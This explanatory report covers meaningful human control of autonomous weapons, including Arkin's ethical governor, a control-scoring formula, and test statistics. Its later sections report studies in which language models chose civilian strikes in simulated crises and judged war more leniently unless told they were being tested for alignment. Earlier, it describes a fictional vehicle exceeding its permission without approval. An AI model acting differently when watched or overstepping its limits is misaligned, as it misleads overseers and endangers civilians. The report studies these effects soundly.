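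Article 36 proposes four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human judgment, with some possibility of intervening; and accountability. It also argues that a larger area or a longer operation always means less control if the surroundings are equally complex, because the user knows less about what the weapon will encounter. A large stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small town. The group gives no numerical limit for area or time.

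### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to give the phrase a definite meaning. They started from a philosophical theory that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. An action driven by a severe phobia fails the first requirement, and one that results from brainwashing fails the second. They then treated a weapon, its users and its designers as one extended decision process, and derived two necessary conditions for control.

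The first is *tracking*, which requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and with the facts on which those reasons depend. A system can produce good results without tracking. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore requires asking what the system would do if the facts were different.

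The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

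Both conditions can be applied to the Harpy, the drone that attacks enemy radars. Suppose a commander sends one for an hour over a mountain valley that contains four enemy radars, all far from any house. The commander wants to destroy equipment that guides missiles and spare everything else. If the enemy moved a radar into a hospital courtyard, the commander would call off the attack, but the Harpy would continue because the signal would still match. The Harpy by itself therefore tracks a signal rather than the commander's reasons.

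The planners can make up for this by limiting where and for how long the Harpy searches. If it searches a valley with no hospital, and for only an hour, which is too short to move a radar to one, the signal is unlikely to lead it to a radar that there is reason not to attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of solution. They would count a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists as under control if separate lanes kept cyclists away from it. The same Harpy would fail the condition if it searched a city for six hours.

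The Harpy satisfies tracing if the commander knows that it attacks any matching emitter and accepts responsibility for the strikes. It does not if the engineers know this limit but assume that commanders will deal with it, while the commander accepts responsibility but wrongly believes, after a hurried course, that the weapon recognises military targets. In that case, nobody both understands the limit and accepts responsibility, as tracing requires.

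The theory has two limits. Control does not make an attack lawful, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say, because a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. They also leave open whose reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is sufficient, so an inspector can use the conditions to decide what to look for but has no threshold for deciding whether a system passes.

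### Three kinds of control measure

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC looked for measures that a military planner could actually take. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort them into three kinds:

- *Limits on the weapon*: restrict its types of target, its area and time of operation and the effects of its munitions, and build in a way to deactivate it.
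- *Limits on the environment*: keep civilians away, for example with an exclusion zone at sea, or with barriers and warnings on land.
- *Human–machine interaction*: let people supervise the weapon, veto an attack or shut the weapon down.

SIPRI and the ICRC tested these measures on fictional scenarios at a workshop in June 2019 and found no combination that suited every case. Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need all three kinds, with stricter measures of one kind where another is weak. They think a weapon that targets people would probably always need live supervision or human approval, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. A weapon that targets only objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances.

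A commander using the Harpy may have few ways to control it. The commander can set limits on the weapon but cannot close off a valley that the enemy holds, and jamming may make supervision impossible. Control then depends almost entirely on the target profile, the area and the time limit. This is awkward for supporters of offensive autonomous weapons, who want them partly for such conditions. A ship defending itself is in a different position because its navy can declare an exclusion zone.

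Supervision can also be ineffective even when the link works. If software proposes a target and an operator approves it without real thought, Boulanin and colleagues regard the system as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Attention fades over long periods, and people generally perform better operating a system than watching it.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that even a carefully designed weapon requires judgment about the particular attack. They say the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate. They put no number on this, so two careful commanders could still disagree about the same attack. But the commanders could argue about specific things, such as whether an hour is too long, which is harder when the standard is "meaningful" control.

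### The responsibility gap

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The worry that autonomous machines create them goes back to the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow. Suppose a munition destroys a school bus that it has classified as a missile launcher. Serious blame, especially criminal blame, is usually fair only if a person had the relevant knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The programmer did not choose this attack. The commander did not choose the bus as a target and may have had no reason to expect the mistake. Blaming the machine would be pointless, so there seems to be nobody to blame.

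In a reply that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, the legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use the weapon only where it will do what they intend. If they use it elsewhere, he argues, the harm results from their own culpable decision. *Meaningful Human Command* goes further, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility.

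This reply works for many of the cases people worry about. A commander who sends the munition over a crowded market is to blame, and so is an official who skips a test or a manufacturer who hides a fault. The reply works less well when the commander could not have understood the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the need for supervision, the staff's ability to switch it off, the risk of enemy tampering and the operators' training. A rule can make the general answerable for all this even if the general cannot judge it. People who rely on computers may also feel less responsible for the results, even when a rule makes them answerable.

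The hardest case for Roorda is one in which everybody took proper care and the bus was still hit, because there may be nobody to blame. But a shell with a hidden defect can also kill civilians without anyone being at fault, and few people would conclude that artillery is impermissible. So this gap in responsibility alone does not seem to justify a ban on all autonomous weapons.

A defect in a shell usually affects only that shell, but software that confuses buses with launchers may make the same mistake in every copy of the weapon. After the first strike on a bus, anyone who keeps using the weapon unchanged can be blamed for the next one. This closes much of the gap in responsibility, but only if someone investigates the first strike and tells the other commanders about the fault.

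The law on states is simpler. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. Victims could therefore have a claim against a state even when no individual is guilty. In practice this may not help them much. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations that governments or security firms had attributed to states, and found almost no compensation or legal consequences.

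### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* rejects constant supervision of military machines because it would lose the speed and resistance to jamming that make autonomy attractive. It proposes treating machines as subordinates under mission command, the approach Western armies already use with people. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to do the job. Kate Devitt, the lead author of the Australian method, had introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a somewhat different idea, in which commanders would write "advance control directives", inspired by the medical directives that patients write before they fall ill.

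The criticism is fair against writers who want a human decision shortly before every attack, but less so against Article 36, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who accept that limits set in advance can provide some of the control.

In the proposal's main example, which is fictional, a driverless vehicle takes a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle can't get its message through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour later, and *Meaningful Human Command* presents the episode as initiative in service of the commander's intent.

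Exceeding its permission to serve a commander's purpose is sensible behaviour for an ambulance but alarming for a weapon. A drone with permission to hunt missile launchers for one hour might lose its link and search for a few minutes beyond the hour, because its commander's purpose was to destroy the launchers. The American directive would require it to break off. Armies give human subordinates latitude partly because of shared training, culture and trust, and *Meaningful Human Command* accepts that mutual trust does not carry over to machines.

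The model could perhaps work for weapons if commanders' orders gave the machine discretion over matters such as its route and speed, but none over its area, time limit or types of target. The proposal would then be quite close to the SIPRI and ICRC measures.

### Bounded autonomy

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen argues that autonomy and human control seem to conflict only because autonomy is misunderstood. The economist Herbert Simon argued that human rationality is bounded, because people reason with simplified models of a world too complex for them. Schraagen applies this idea to machines, which act by themselves only within a simplified model and limits that people supply. He distinguishes *platform autonomy*, the weapon's ability to select and engage targets, from *mission autonomy*, which covers what the weapon should do and within which constraints, and which belongs to people. A Harpy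 can have platform autonomy and still be under human control, because people chose its target criteria, tested it and sent it.

The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control before activation does not show that control is unnecessary afterwards. Schraagen replies that it is unclear why anyone would want control over a Harpy after activation, unless they distrusted its criteria or its testing. Schraagen overlooks the radar in the hospital courtyard. Even with the right criteria and thorough testing, attacking it would be wrong because the facts had changed. For the same reason, Schraagen is too quick to say that the Harpy would comply with proportionality. Mission autonomy is enough only if the limits are tight enough to make such changes unlikely.

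Schraagen's better argument against requiring live supervision is that targeting may involve hundreds of people over months, and they can often judge an attack more carefully than one operator under fire. Schraagen draws on Mary Cummings, an engineer, who argues that people who programme a Tomahawk cruise missile in advance are less likely to make mistakes than operators who are short of time and overloaded with information. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, adds that a very strict standard could harm civilians. If operators had to see the whole target area and be able to abort every attack, entire classes of precision-guided weapons would be unlawful, and armies might use less accurate ones instead.

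The Tomahawk example assumes a fixed, well-mapped building. For targets that move or appear unexpectedly, Cummings would require rigorous tests to prove that the weapon performs better than people in similar circumstances. This replaces human control with certification, so the argument depends on whether such tests are possible.

### Putting a number on control

Nayak and colleagues turn control into a score. They designed it for cyber weapons that choose their own targets, but the arithmetic would work for a munition. A system gets between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions: how well the state understands it (U), can predict its targets (P), can override it (O), has time to react (T) and can audit its actions afterwards (A). The total is

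0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The pass mark depends on the targets:

0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the highest probability of being civilian among the possible targets, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Nayak and colleagues chose the weights themselves and set R at 15, a figure they acknowledge no court has adopted. If π is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.595 + 0.28, or 0.875.

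All twelve totals in Nayak and colleagues' table follow correctly from the scores and weights. The eleven real operations get between 0.19 and 0.66, and an imaginary, well-governed defensive system gets 0.91. Some of the commentary is less reliable. NotPetya, WannaCry and Industroyer2 all score lower on prediction than on override, yet Nayak and colleagues call override the binding constraint in every real case, whatever the weights. Where public records lacked the information, they used the lower score, which favours their finding that no real operation passes, although they say it works against it.

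Nayak and colleagues also had three instances of a large language model score the cases independently. The three agreed closely, but scored the imaginary system, the only example of a compliant system, at 0.80 to 0.82, below the pass mark. The paper acknowledges that the system's passing score did not replicate.

A more basic problem is that a weighted average lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another. Nayak and colleagues deny that any dimension can be traded away for a higher total, but their formula allows it. A system that nobody can stop can still score 0.70, which fails when π is 0.85 but passes once π falls to 0.60. The pass mark is lower still for clearly military targets.

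Take a munition that hunts military radars and has no abort function. If π is 0.1, the pass mark is 0.07 + 0.28, or 0.35. Suppose its users understand and predict it moderately well:

| Dimension | Weight | Without logs | With full logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Predict | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | **0.30** | **0.40** |

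The munition fails without logs but passes if its users keep complete records and let an outside body review them, even though the users still cannot stop it. A high audit score can therefore hide the lack of any means to intervene, at least for targets that are probably military, but not for the mostly civilian targets that Nayak and colleagues had in mind.

The formula also sets a pass mark of 0.98 for purely civilian targets, so a system with perfect scores would pass. But IHL forbids deliberately attacking a working civilian hospital, however well the attacker controls the weapon.

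Nayak and colleagues note that a system with an override score of only 0.60 can reach the required total if its other scores are perfect, so they want assessors to check each of the five dimensions separately as well. The munition would fail the override check, which requires a score of about 0.93. But any system that passes all five checks also reaches the required total, so checking the total doesn't change which systems are approved.

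The proposed treaty text nevertheless relies on the total score. A state could escape responsibility for harm by showing that its system had scored above the pass mark at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The text does not require a separate check on override.

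## Software that checks a weapon's action against rules: designs and simulations

The ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) reports that many states agree the designers of military AI must take IHL into account from the start, and calls for realistic expectations of AI that is "lawful by design". The most literal way to do this is to write the rules into the weapon's software. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried this between 2007 and 2012 with US Army funding, and called the result an "ethical governor". The evidence for the governor and its successors comes from paper designs and simulations.

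### The ethical governor

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe a governor, a component added between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the chosen action is to fire, the governor allows, changes or blocks it. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

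The software works from two sets of rules, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when a military may use force on a particular mission. Obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys, come only from the rules of engagement. The software stores each rule as a plain description with a logical formula. One formula, for example, prohibits the robot from firing if the software has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

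A proposed attack has to pass these tests in order:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The software has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies.
5. A separate estimate finds a way to attack that is proportionate.

If any test fails, the robot holds fire. When a prohibition is the reason, the governor also reports which one. The fourth test makes the design more cautious, because the absence of a prohibition is not enough to permit an attack.

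For the fifth test, the software predicts the harm from each combination of available weapon, firing pattern and release point. It then looks for one that will probably destroy the target with the least damage to civilians and their property. The 2009 prototype then checked the predicted harm against the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 justified no civilian harm, 2 justified low harm, 3 or 4 justified medium harm, and 5 justified even high harm. The search is needed because the weapon most likely to succeed may also endanger civilians over a wider area. Against a small convoy, a guided bomb had a 90% chance of success but endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had only a 20% chance but endangered civilians within 20 feet. All these figures were hypothetical.

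### The gathering at the cemetery

In one demonstration, loosely modelled on a real event, a simulated drone flies a set route. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked zones. In one zone it finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. The researchers had set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so it proposes to fire. The governor receives four facts about the target: it has been identified, it is a group of soldiers, it is inside the zone, and it is near a cultural landmark (the designers counted the cemetery as one). The landmark prohibition applies, so the governor blocks the attack and the commander learns why.

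The simulation tested whether the program draws the right conclusion from correct facts. It supplied those facts, so it didn't test whether a camera can tell soldiers from mourners or a cemetery from a park. The drone held fire because the landmark rule covered the cemetery, not because of who was there. If the funeral had taken place in an open field, that rule would not have applied, and the safety of any civilian mourners would have depended on the estimate of harm and on the sensors recognising them as civilians.

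The proportionality estimate had its own scenario, in which an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor moves the bomb's release point until neither building would be damaged, then permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die. Whether their deaths would be excessive depends on how important it was to destroy the convoy, which the programmers had rated in advance.

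Arkin's group added another safeguard for attacks that go wrong. After each strike, the software compares the civilian harm it can detect with the harm it predicted. If the detected harm is greater, the software raises a number that Arkin and colleagues call "guilt", though they make clear that the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the number reaches its maximum, the robot can't fire any weapon until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator overrides the block and takes responsibility.

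This is a sensible precaution for a machine that might otherwise repeat its mistake, but it only works if someone notices the deaths. In the simulated mission, troops on the ground had to report that a bomb had killed two civilians. The formula also gives the same harm less weight when the mission is more important.

### Could a machine obey the law better than a soldier?

Arkin argues more broadly that autonomous weapons could eventually act more humanely than human soldiers. Robots can process information faster, carry more kinds of sensor and combine reports from many vantage points. A robot also has no fear or anger, and since it does not need to protect its own life, it can wait or move closer when the situation is unclear. Arkin and colleagues also argue that the law of war already largely incorporates compassion, so a robot that strictly obeyed the law would show compassion. Soldiers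 sometimes kill civilians out of panic or revenge, so even an imperfect robot would save lives if it killed civilians less often than soldiers do.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, and Andreas Matthias, the philosopher who wrote about responsibility gaps, made two main objections between them. One is that the governor depends on accurate perception. If the software mistakes a shepherd's stick for a rifle, the shepherd can be killed even if every later step works as designed. The law requires attackers to spare civilians, but it does not describe what a civilian looks like. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding sheep or a soldier about to surrender, and telling them apart requires understanding what is happening around him.

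Arkin and colleagues concede much of this. They assume that the robot can identify targets accurately, and admit that the technology of the time could not do so in most situations. They reply that machines will probably become better at this than people, and that until then an uncertain robot can look for more evidence before it shoots. Image recognition has since improved a great deal, which strengthens the reply for tanks and ships, but it is weaker for people, whose status can depend on what they intend. Holding fire when uncertain also helps only if the software's confidence matches its accuracy, and recognition software can be highly confident when it is wrong.

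The other objection is that proportionality is a matter of judgment and can't be calculated. There is no common unit for civilian lives and military advantage, and the law leaves the comparison to a commander. In the prototype, a target rated 5 justified even high civilian harm, so the estimate could never stop an attack on the most important targets. A finer scale would help, but someone would still have to choose the numbers in advance, and would be making the legally required judgment by choosing them.

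Arkin's reply draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's "principle of double intention", under which attackers must not intend civilian harm and must actively try to reduce it. The governor considers more ways to attack than a typical soldier would, so it may find a less harmful one. This seems right, but it answers only part of the objection. Computers are good at searching for the least harmful way to hit a convoy, but a faster search does not help decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

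In a later paper for the United Nations, Arkin argues that a robot, like a soldier, may use lethal force only in support of an assigned mission, so a human is still in the loop at the highest level. A commander could therefore judge proportionality when assigning the mission, but that judgment would go out of date as people moved around. An onboard governor was supposed to solve this problem. Sharkey and Suchman remained critical and later co-wrote the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, which argues that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force.

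It is unclear what the Pentagon thought of the prototype. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers finish such a project, "hand it in, and get little or no feedback". In an interview with Robohub, Arkin also described a civilian version of the governor for health care.

### A weapon that can only refuse

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose a much more modest approach, which they call "minimally-just autonomy". The software would only avert attacks on protected symbols such as the Red Cross emblem, on protected sites and on people signalling surrender. It would not choose targets or weigh lives. Galliott argues that fears about speculative AI have hindered efforts to make existing weapons comply better with the law.

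Suppose a crew fires a missile at a building it believes is a headquarters. Close to the target, the missile's camera detects a red cross on the roof, and the missile turns away to a safe spot. If the camera misses the cross, the missile hits the building, as an ordinary missile would have, so the patients are no worse off. If the camera mistakes something like a red tarpaulin for a cross, the missile turns away from a lawful target. Sharkey's objection about perception is much weaker here than against the governor, because people still pick the target and the software can only rule targets out.

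However, the design protects only what carries a recognisable mark, which the taxi and the apartment building in Arkin's scenario do not. A crew that trusts the missile to catch mistakes may also check its targets less carefully, which could leave the patients worse off than they would be without the design.

The most obvious objection is that an enemy would paint red crosses on its missile launchers. IHL forbids this, but a camera cannot tell a genuine cross from a false one. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a technical solution, an emblem that software could detect on several frequencies. It would also help real hospitals, since a weapon fired from far away may never get a clear view of a painted cross. The paper acknowledges that people could misuse a new emblem too, and considers encryption and authentication to prevent this.

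An authenticated signal would be harder to fake than a painted cross, but the warring sides would have to trust whoever issued it, and an ambulance with a genuine signal could still carry ammunition. Alternatively, an operator could look at the evidence and override the software's refusal, but only while the radio link works. With either approach, the direct effect of a false cross is to spare a launcher, not to kill a patient. The greater danger is probably that an army would switch the software off if it kept losing targets to false crosses.

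### ASIMOV and the attempt to measure ethical readiness

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, returned to the subject in 2024 with a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme aims to measure objectively how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to perform in it.

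By December 2024, DARPA had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). CoVar, a Virginia company, received $8 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, 2024). Arkin joined a team with the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes the team's method.

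They start from the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Since nobody can prove that directly, they divide it into claims about the Pentagon's five ethical principles, and keep dividing until they reach claims that observation can settle. A weapon's score then depends on three components:

- *Ethical difficulty*: how hard the mission is, which assessors score beforehand.
- *Ethical capability*: what the weapon's specifications, design and test records support, also scored beforehand.
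- *Ethical activity*: how the weapon behaves across many simulated variations of the mission.

For each principle, the weapon gets a number and sometimes a letter. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it improves on that minimum by some percentage. Letters mark abilities the law doesn't require, so a weapon rated 1A would only just be lawful but would have an ability meant to reduce civilian harm.

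The example mission is one Arkin had used 15 years earlier, with the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. The new method is more demanding because it varies the scene many times and records how the weapon senses its target as well as how it reasons. The percentages are harder to defend, because an attack that endangers half as many civilians is an improvement but not clearly 50% more lawful.

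Arkin and colleagues report no scores, and no ASIMOV team appears to have published a rating for an actual weapon. Without published scores, outsiders can't check whether two teams assessing the same weapon would score it similarly, which is the most basic property of such a measure.

### Language models in simulated targeting

Arkin had to write out every rule by hand, but a large language model is trained on text that includes the Geneva Conventions and can apply them to situations that no programmer listed. Militaries are adopting such models for planning and decision support, so researchers have begun using simulations to count how often the models' choices violate the law.

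Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether eight models would refuse prompts that openly asked them to break the law, for example by giving advice on targeting civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90% of the 322 prompts, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98%.

GPT-4o did much worse in simulations where nobody asked it to do anything illegal. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o (released in 2024), Llama 3.1 (2024) and Gemini 2.5 (2025). In each run, one model played all six invented countries, which took three actions a turn for 14 turns. They chose from 30 possible actions, 15 of which were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and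 five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The six countries took 252 actions in a full run, so even Llama chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. That rate can still be serious in a system that makes thousands of suggestions. The strikes also became more harmful as a crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty estimate based on past attacks, from 5 deaths for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that would not be visible in a single-question test.

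Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression because half its options were strikes. The study also had no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether the models did worse than officers would have. The dual-use strikes may have been lawful, since a proportionate attack on a bridge that carries enemy supplies can be legal. The difference between models is better supported, and it suggests that a military choosing a model is also choosing how much legal risk to accept.

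Newer models have done better on a different test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model proposed a course of action and was scored on how often it respected the legal limits that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three large open models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick, scored between 75% and 83%. Three small ones, Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-3 Mini and Llama-3.2-3B, scored between 31% and 39%, and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

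The small models matter because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only a model that fits on board. Engineers often compress models to make them fit, but compression lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 31% to 7.5%. The compressed model still took 17 seconds on average to answer, longer than the five seconds the benchmark allowed.

Most violations seem to have occurred because the models did not identify that a limit applied. Refusal rates were a poor guide to how well a model understood the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often in the rest. The three closed models all refused scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any from the former Soviet region, although the violence was comparable.

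The grading has two weaknesses. First, the three language models that graded the answers by majority vote (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were among the nine being tested. Second, the grading of disproportionate force, the largest category with 38% of violations, depends on a checklist. Three experts in military law wrote the checklists from past cases, which is more careful than Arkin's scale of 1 to 5, but a commander could reasonably disagree with them about a particular attack. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) similarly warn in *Testing the Limits* that software used in the field can narrow a commander's judgment by turning such assessments into numerical thresholds.

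*ARMOR 2025* (2026) also found serious gaps when it tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on military doctrine. But all these scores may depend on whether a model treats the exercise as a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's score went down.

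Chupilkin asked about starting wars rather than choosing targets, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If the direction of the effect does, a model would look more restrained in a test it can recognize as a safety test than it would be at a headquarters. It could look less restrained in an obvious war game if it treats the game as fiction. Shoker and Dorsey add that a model that passes a static test may behave very differently in a targeting cell that handles thousands of outputs and gives people seconds to judge each one. They want militaries to test the whole setup, including the data, interface, operators and pace of work.

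Language models also lack the governor's main advantage, which is that an investigator can read its rules and see which one blocked an attack. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) points out that a language model has to interpret even explicit instructions about when an AI agent must consult a person, and the user may be unable to tell how it did so. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. In its simulated missions, a language model proposes actions and a separate program checks each one, together with those before it, against written rules. This check can still fail if someone forges the evidence the program relies on.

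## Tests, statistics and safety cases

The simulations of Arkin's ethical governor gave it correct facts about every target. A real weapon must get its facts from sensors, and engineers test how well it does so in four stages. In *verification*, they check that hardware and software meet their specification, for example that a drone's navigation code keeps it inside the area its operator has set. In *developmental testing*, they measure the whole system's capabilities while its designers can still change it. In *operational testing*, ordinary soldiers use the weapon under realistic conditions, against people playing the enemy. In *monitoring*, after the weapon is fielded, users and engineers watch for faults that did not appear in the trials.

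The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that testers start mostly with computer models, add simulators that real operators control, and gradually bring in real vehicles on a range. A crewed vehicle is easier to test because its driver can notice fog and slow down. Without a driver, the system has to handle such conditions itself, and much of the responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designers and testers. Weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions can combine in billions or trillions of ways, so testers can only try a sample.

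A sample of tests is less informative for an autonomous weapon than for an ordinary one, because the software learned from examples instead of following written rules, conditions change, and the enemy adapts.

| Stage | Learned software | Changing conditions | Adaptive enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Nobody can fully specify what a missile launcher looks like | A specification written for desert may leave out snow | The next disguise is not in the specification |
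| Developmental testing | A small change in a picture can change the answer | A range has only some kinds of weather and terrain | Testers have to guess which decoys and jammers they will face |
| Operational testing | Retraining can make earlier results invalid | A few weeks of trials cover one season | Troops playing the enemy may lack its equipment and ingenuity |
| Monitoring | The software may be confident when it is wrong | Test results go out of date as the front moves | The enemy learns from each engagement |

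*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) turns some of the Pentagon's principles into things to measure in operational tests. Evaluators must consider the five ethical principles, how well people can interpret the model's decisions, how often the system performs unintended tasks, and what happens when engineers compress a model to fit it on different hardware.

The manual's best rule is that testers keep an independent set of examples that developers never see, including some unlike the training data. Developers train and tune the model on other examples and share a further set with the testers. Without the independent set, developers could improve the score by fitting the model to the test, even if it got no better at handling new examples.

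But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI (models that produce text, images or plans) or to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The Pentagon intends to add them when test methods mature. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the rules for buying software. The core documents of those rules require testing, but they are less specific about when to accept a system whose performance varies from run to run and leave that to supplementary guidance.

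### When most alarms are false

Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. Its image recogniser flags 95% of the military vehicles, but also 5% of the civilian ones.

| | Vehicles in the area | Vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 10 | 9.5 |
| Civilian | 990 | 49.5 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | **59** |

On average over many such searches, only 9.5 of the 59 flagged vehicles, or 16%, are military. A weapon that attacked everything it flagged would hit about five civilian vehicles for each military one.

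The recogniser would do much better against an armoured column. If 900 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, it would flag 855 of them and five civilian ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be correct. On a test set that was half military, 95% of its flags would be correct, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure. A buyer therefore needs both error rates and an estimate of how many civilian vehicles will be in the area where the weapon will search.

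To make 90% of the flags correct in the first area, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. If the recogniser checked each flagged vehicle again and its errors were independent, 78% of the vehicles it flagged twice would be military. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a bus that looks like a launcher in one picture is likely to look like one in the next. Using a different kind of sensor would help more, as would having a commander limit the search to a road that only the enemy uses.

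### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Now suppose an army wants to show that a weapon makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. The army wants that chance to be at most 5%, so that a clean record would be surprising if the weapon were really that bad:

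0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

A programme needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The number of failure-free trials required is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. At 20 live firings a day, the trials would take just over four years, and a test plan that allowed for one failure would need about 47,000 trials. A programme with 100 perfect firings, which would be a lot for an expensive missile, could only show that the failure rate was below about 3%.

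The calculation also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet even on a test range, and harder in war.

The trials have to be independent. Suppose testers fly 300 missions and the drone makes 100 decisions on each, all in the same light and over the same ground. If the decisions on a mission tend to succeed or fail together, the 30,000 decisions provide evidence closer to that of 300 trials, which would support a limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 100.

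The test conditions also have to resemble those of use. Suppose the weapon never fails on the range, but in 1% of engagements the enemy uses a decoy that fools it half the time. The failure rate is then at least 0.5%, which is 50 times the limit. If the decoy works, the enemy will use it more often and the failure rate will rise.

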